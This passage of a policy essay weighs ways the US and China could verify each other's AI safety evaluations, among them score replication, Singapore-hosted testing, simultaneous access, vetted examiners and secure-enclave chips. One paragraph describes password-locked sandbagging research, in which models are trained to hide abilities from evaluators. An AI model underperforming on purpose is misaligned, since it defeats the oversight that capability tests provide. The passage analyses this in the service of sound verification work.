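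Suppose the developer reported that its model solved 12 of 200 exercises, but when CAISI repeats the test, the model solves 30. If both had run the same test on the same model, luck would produce a gap that wide only about three times in a thousand. Once CAISI had ruled out differences in how the two sides ran the test, it would have strong grounds for an accusation. The developer would also have to publish the version it tested, because the check fails if the developer keeps improving the model afterward.

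China could not check American scores this way because the leading US developers don't publish their weights. Even if a Chinese institute could buy access to the finished product, it would be testing a version with safeguards, so an honest score could look false. A private evaluator with deep access, such as METR, could repeat the test and confirm the score, but China would have to trust METR.

A developer can also report an accurate score for a model that it has trained to do badly. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. A developer could do the same and unlock the abilities only in its own copy. The evaluator might find them later by fine-tuning the published weights, but it cannot do this with a closed model.

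The tests themselves also reveal information. Someone who receives an exercise about breaking into a particular make of water-treatment controller learns that its author considers that equipment vulnerable, and perhaps how to attack it. The NSA is very unlikely to send Beijing the classified tests it uses under the June 2026 order. The two sides would do better to swap tests for dangers they share, such as a model helping a terrorist grow a pathogen or trying to escape human control. Biology tests still need care, because the questions can reveal which steps experts consider hardest.

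### Testing in Singapore

A third country, most obviously Singapore, could run the tests and report to both governments. Singapore's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, belongs to an international network of such institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, including people from leading American developers and from Tsinghua University in Beijing, to agree on priorities for safety research.

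China was not among the network's ten founding members, which include the United States, and had not joined by the end of 2025. Its joint tests therefore show what Singapore can do, but not whether China would accept Singapore as a host. The first test used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. A later test, led by Singapore and Japan, covered models' safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin. The models were already public, so no institute had to protect an unreleased product.

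Singapore is well suited to holding a leaker accountable. A developer could sue the testing institute in courts that foreign companies already use for large disputes. Singapore would also lose a lot if it betrayed the United States or China, since it trades heavily with both and profits from its reputation as neutral ground.

Neither deterrent works against a spy who signed nothing. An institute with records of the weaknesses in the best American and Chinese models would be one of the most attractive targets for intelligence services, including those of both countries. Russian officers targeted the OPCW in The Hague for much less valuable information. The developers could reduce the danger by keeping the model weights at home and letting Singapore's evaluators test the models through an interface, but the institute would still store the models' answers and its own findings.

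Each government could also doubt that Singapore is neutral. The US Navy uses Singapore's port, and Singapore's air force buys American fighter jets. Beijing blocked Manus's sale to Meta even after the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore, so moving there does not put a company beyond China's reach. A Chinese evaluator might also need a US licence to run its tests in Singapore, because the American chip rules of 16 November cover advanced chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres.

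A larger international body looks less likely. Trump told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). An arrangement between two governments and one host might avoid that label.

### Opening at the same moment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion on its territory, in Nevada in August and in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. The two countries had been arguing for years about how to check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The joint experiment helped them agree on measurement rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

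Two AI developers could open their models in a similar exchange. An American and a Chinese evaluator would each get an account on the other side's unreleased model, starting at the same hour. If one developer closed its account early, the other could close its own within minutes. Neither developer would have to go first, as the United States did in 1988.

Each side would also hold a secret with which to retaliate. If r is what the cheater would lose when the victim leaks in return, the earlier condition without a court becomes

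g ≤ q(r + δv/(1−δ))

With the earlier numbers, the gain from cheating, g, is 3 and future access is worth 9. Without retaliation, the promise holds if the victim has at least a one-in-three chance of tracing the leak. If both secrets are equally valuable, the loss from retaliation, r, is also 3, and a one-in-four chance is enough, because 0.25 × (3 + 9) = 3. If victims trace only one leak in ten, r would have to be 21, seven times what the cheater gained. Opening together therefore helps when leaks are fairly easy to trace, but does little against an intelligence service whose leaks can't be traced.

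It also requires both sides to have something similar at stake, so two closed models, such as a future Qwen and a future Claude, would make a fairer exchange than a closed model and one whose weights are due to be released next month.

### Examiners on the developer's payroll

A developer could instead employ examiners whom the other government has vetted, as Huawei did in Banbury. For example, Alibaba might open an office in Virginia, hire Americans with US security clearance, and let them test an unreleased Qwen model and report to CAISI. As their employer, Alibaba could log every question they asked the model and dismiss anyone who broke the rules, so leaks would be easier to detect and punish.

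Alibaba would still suspect that its examiners worked for American intelligence, and an employment contract could not prevent that. CAISI, in turn, would worry that examiners paid by Alibaba would soften their reports. In Britain, an official oversight board and yearly audits dealt with that second problem.

The reverse, with engineers cleared by China working inside an American developer, is much harder to imagine because of China's intelligence law and US export rules on technical documents. Few AI developers in either country currently earn enough in the other to justify the cost of such an office.

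### Hardware that returns only the score

Secure hardware could reduce what the evaluator learns to almost nothing. Some modern chips have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would go roughly as follows:

1. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test and mark the answers.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
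3. The chip produces a signed certificate showing that it is running the approved program and nothing else.
4. Both sides check the certificate and send their keys to the sealed area.
5. The chip runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases the rest.

If the agreed result is the total out of 200 exercises, it has 201 possible values and fits in one byte. The evaluator in the London example took away 10,000 full answers. The hardware also protects the evaluator, because the developer never sees the questions. Of all the arrangements, this one most reduces the gain from a leak and relies least on promises.

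From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a similar system for nuclear inspections. Its instruments could measure plutonium from weapons inside a closed container and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors could confirm what was inside without learning a warhead's design. No country adopted the system.

The method fails if either side distrusts the chip. The certificate depends on secret keys that the manufacturer builds in, and the leading chips with sealed areas come from American companies. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over suspected hidden access to a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that such access existed. A Chinese developer would be putting its weights inside a machine that it thinks Americans might be able to open. Chinese chips would give the American side the same reason for distrust,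 and the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules.

The chips are also vulnerable to anyone with physical access to them. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory, and extracted the keys behind the certificates of Intel and AMD processors. Either government would have far more money and skill for such an attack, so one side would have to guard the machine against the other, or both would have to guard it together.

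Arms-control researchers have a partial remedy, in which the two sides build several identical machines and the inspecting side picks one at random to use and another to take apart. This would probably expose a machine altered after it left the factory, but it would be much less likely to expose a weakness that the manufacturer had designed into every copy.

A single score is also a thin result, because a program that both sides approved weeks earlier cannot follow up anything unexpected.

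### Starting with models that have lost their secrets

Governments could try most of these arrangements on models whose secrets are no longer worth stealing. Exchanging methods requires no model at all.

| Arrangement | A low-risk first version | What it would leave unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Running the other side's tests | Open-weight models from both countries, such as Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss | Whether a developer reports honestly on a model nobody else can check |
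| Testing in a third country | Singapore compares the same published models with both governments watching | Whether the host can keep a valuable secret |
| Opening at the same moment | Two closed models that newer ones have replaced | Whether either side would show its current best |
| Examiners on the payroll | None that would justify the cost of an office | Almost everything |
| Secure hardware | A published model with a planted password, which both sides' engineers try to extract | Whether a state would reveal a successful attack |

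A trial of the chip in the last row might not reveal a break-in, because an intelligence service that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and wait for a real model.

Good behaviour with an old model also proves little about how an evaluator will behave with a new one. If a leak has a one-in-ten chance of being traced, and a traced leak ends future access worth 9 to the evaluator, it gains by leaking any secret worth more than 0.9 to it. A secret about an old model may be worth 0.3 and one about an unreleased model 3, so the same evaluator could keep every secret about old models and still leak the one about the unreleased model.

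AI secrets lose value quickly, though old closed models are still worth something because a developer may reuse the same design in the next generation. The two sides could therefore raise the stakes slowly, starting with models a year old, then six months, then three, and stopping when either side considered the next step too risky. A leak during the early rounds would do limited damage. Each new round would also give the evaluators another reason to behave, provided that neither government expected it to be the last.
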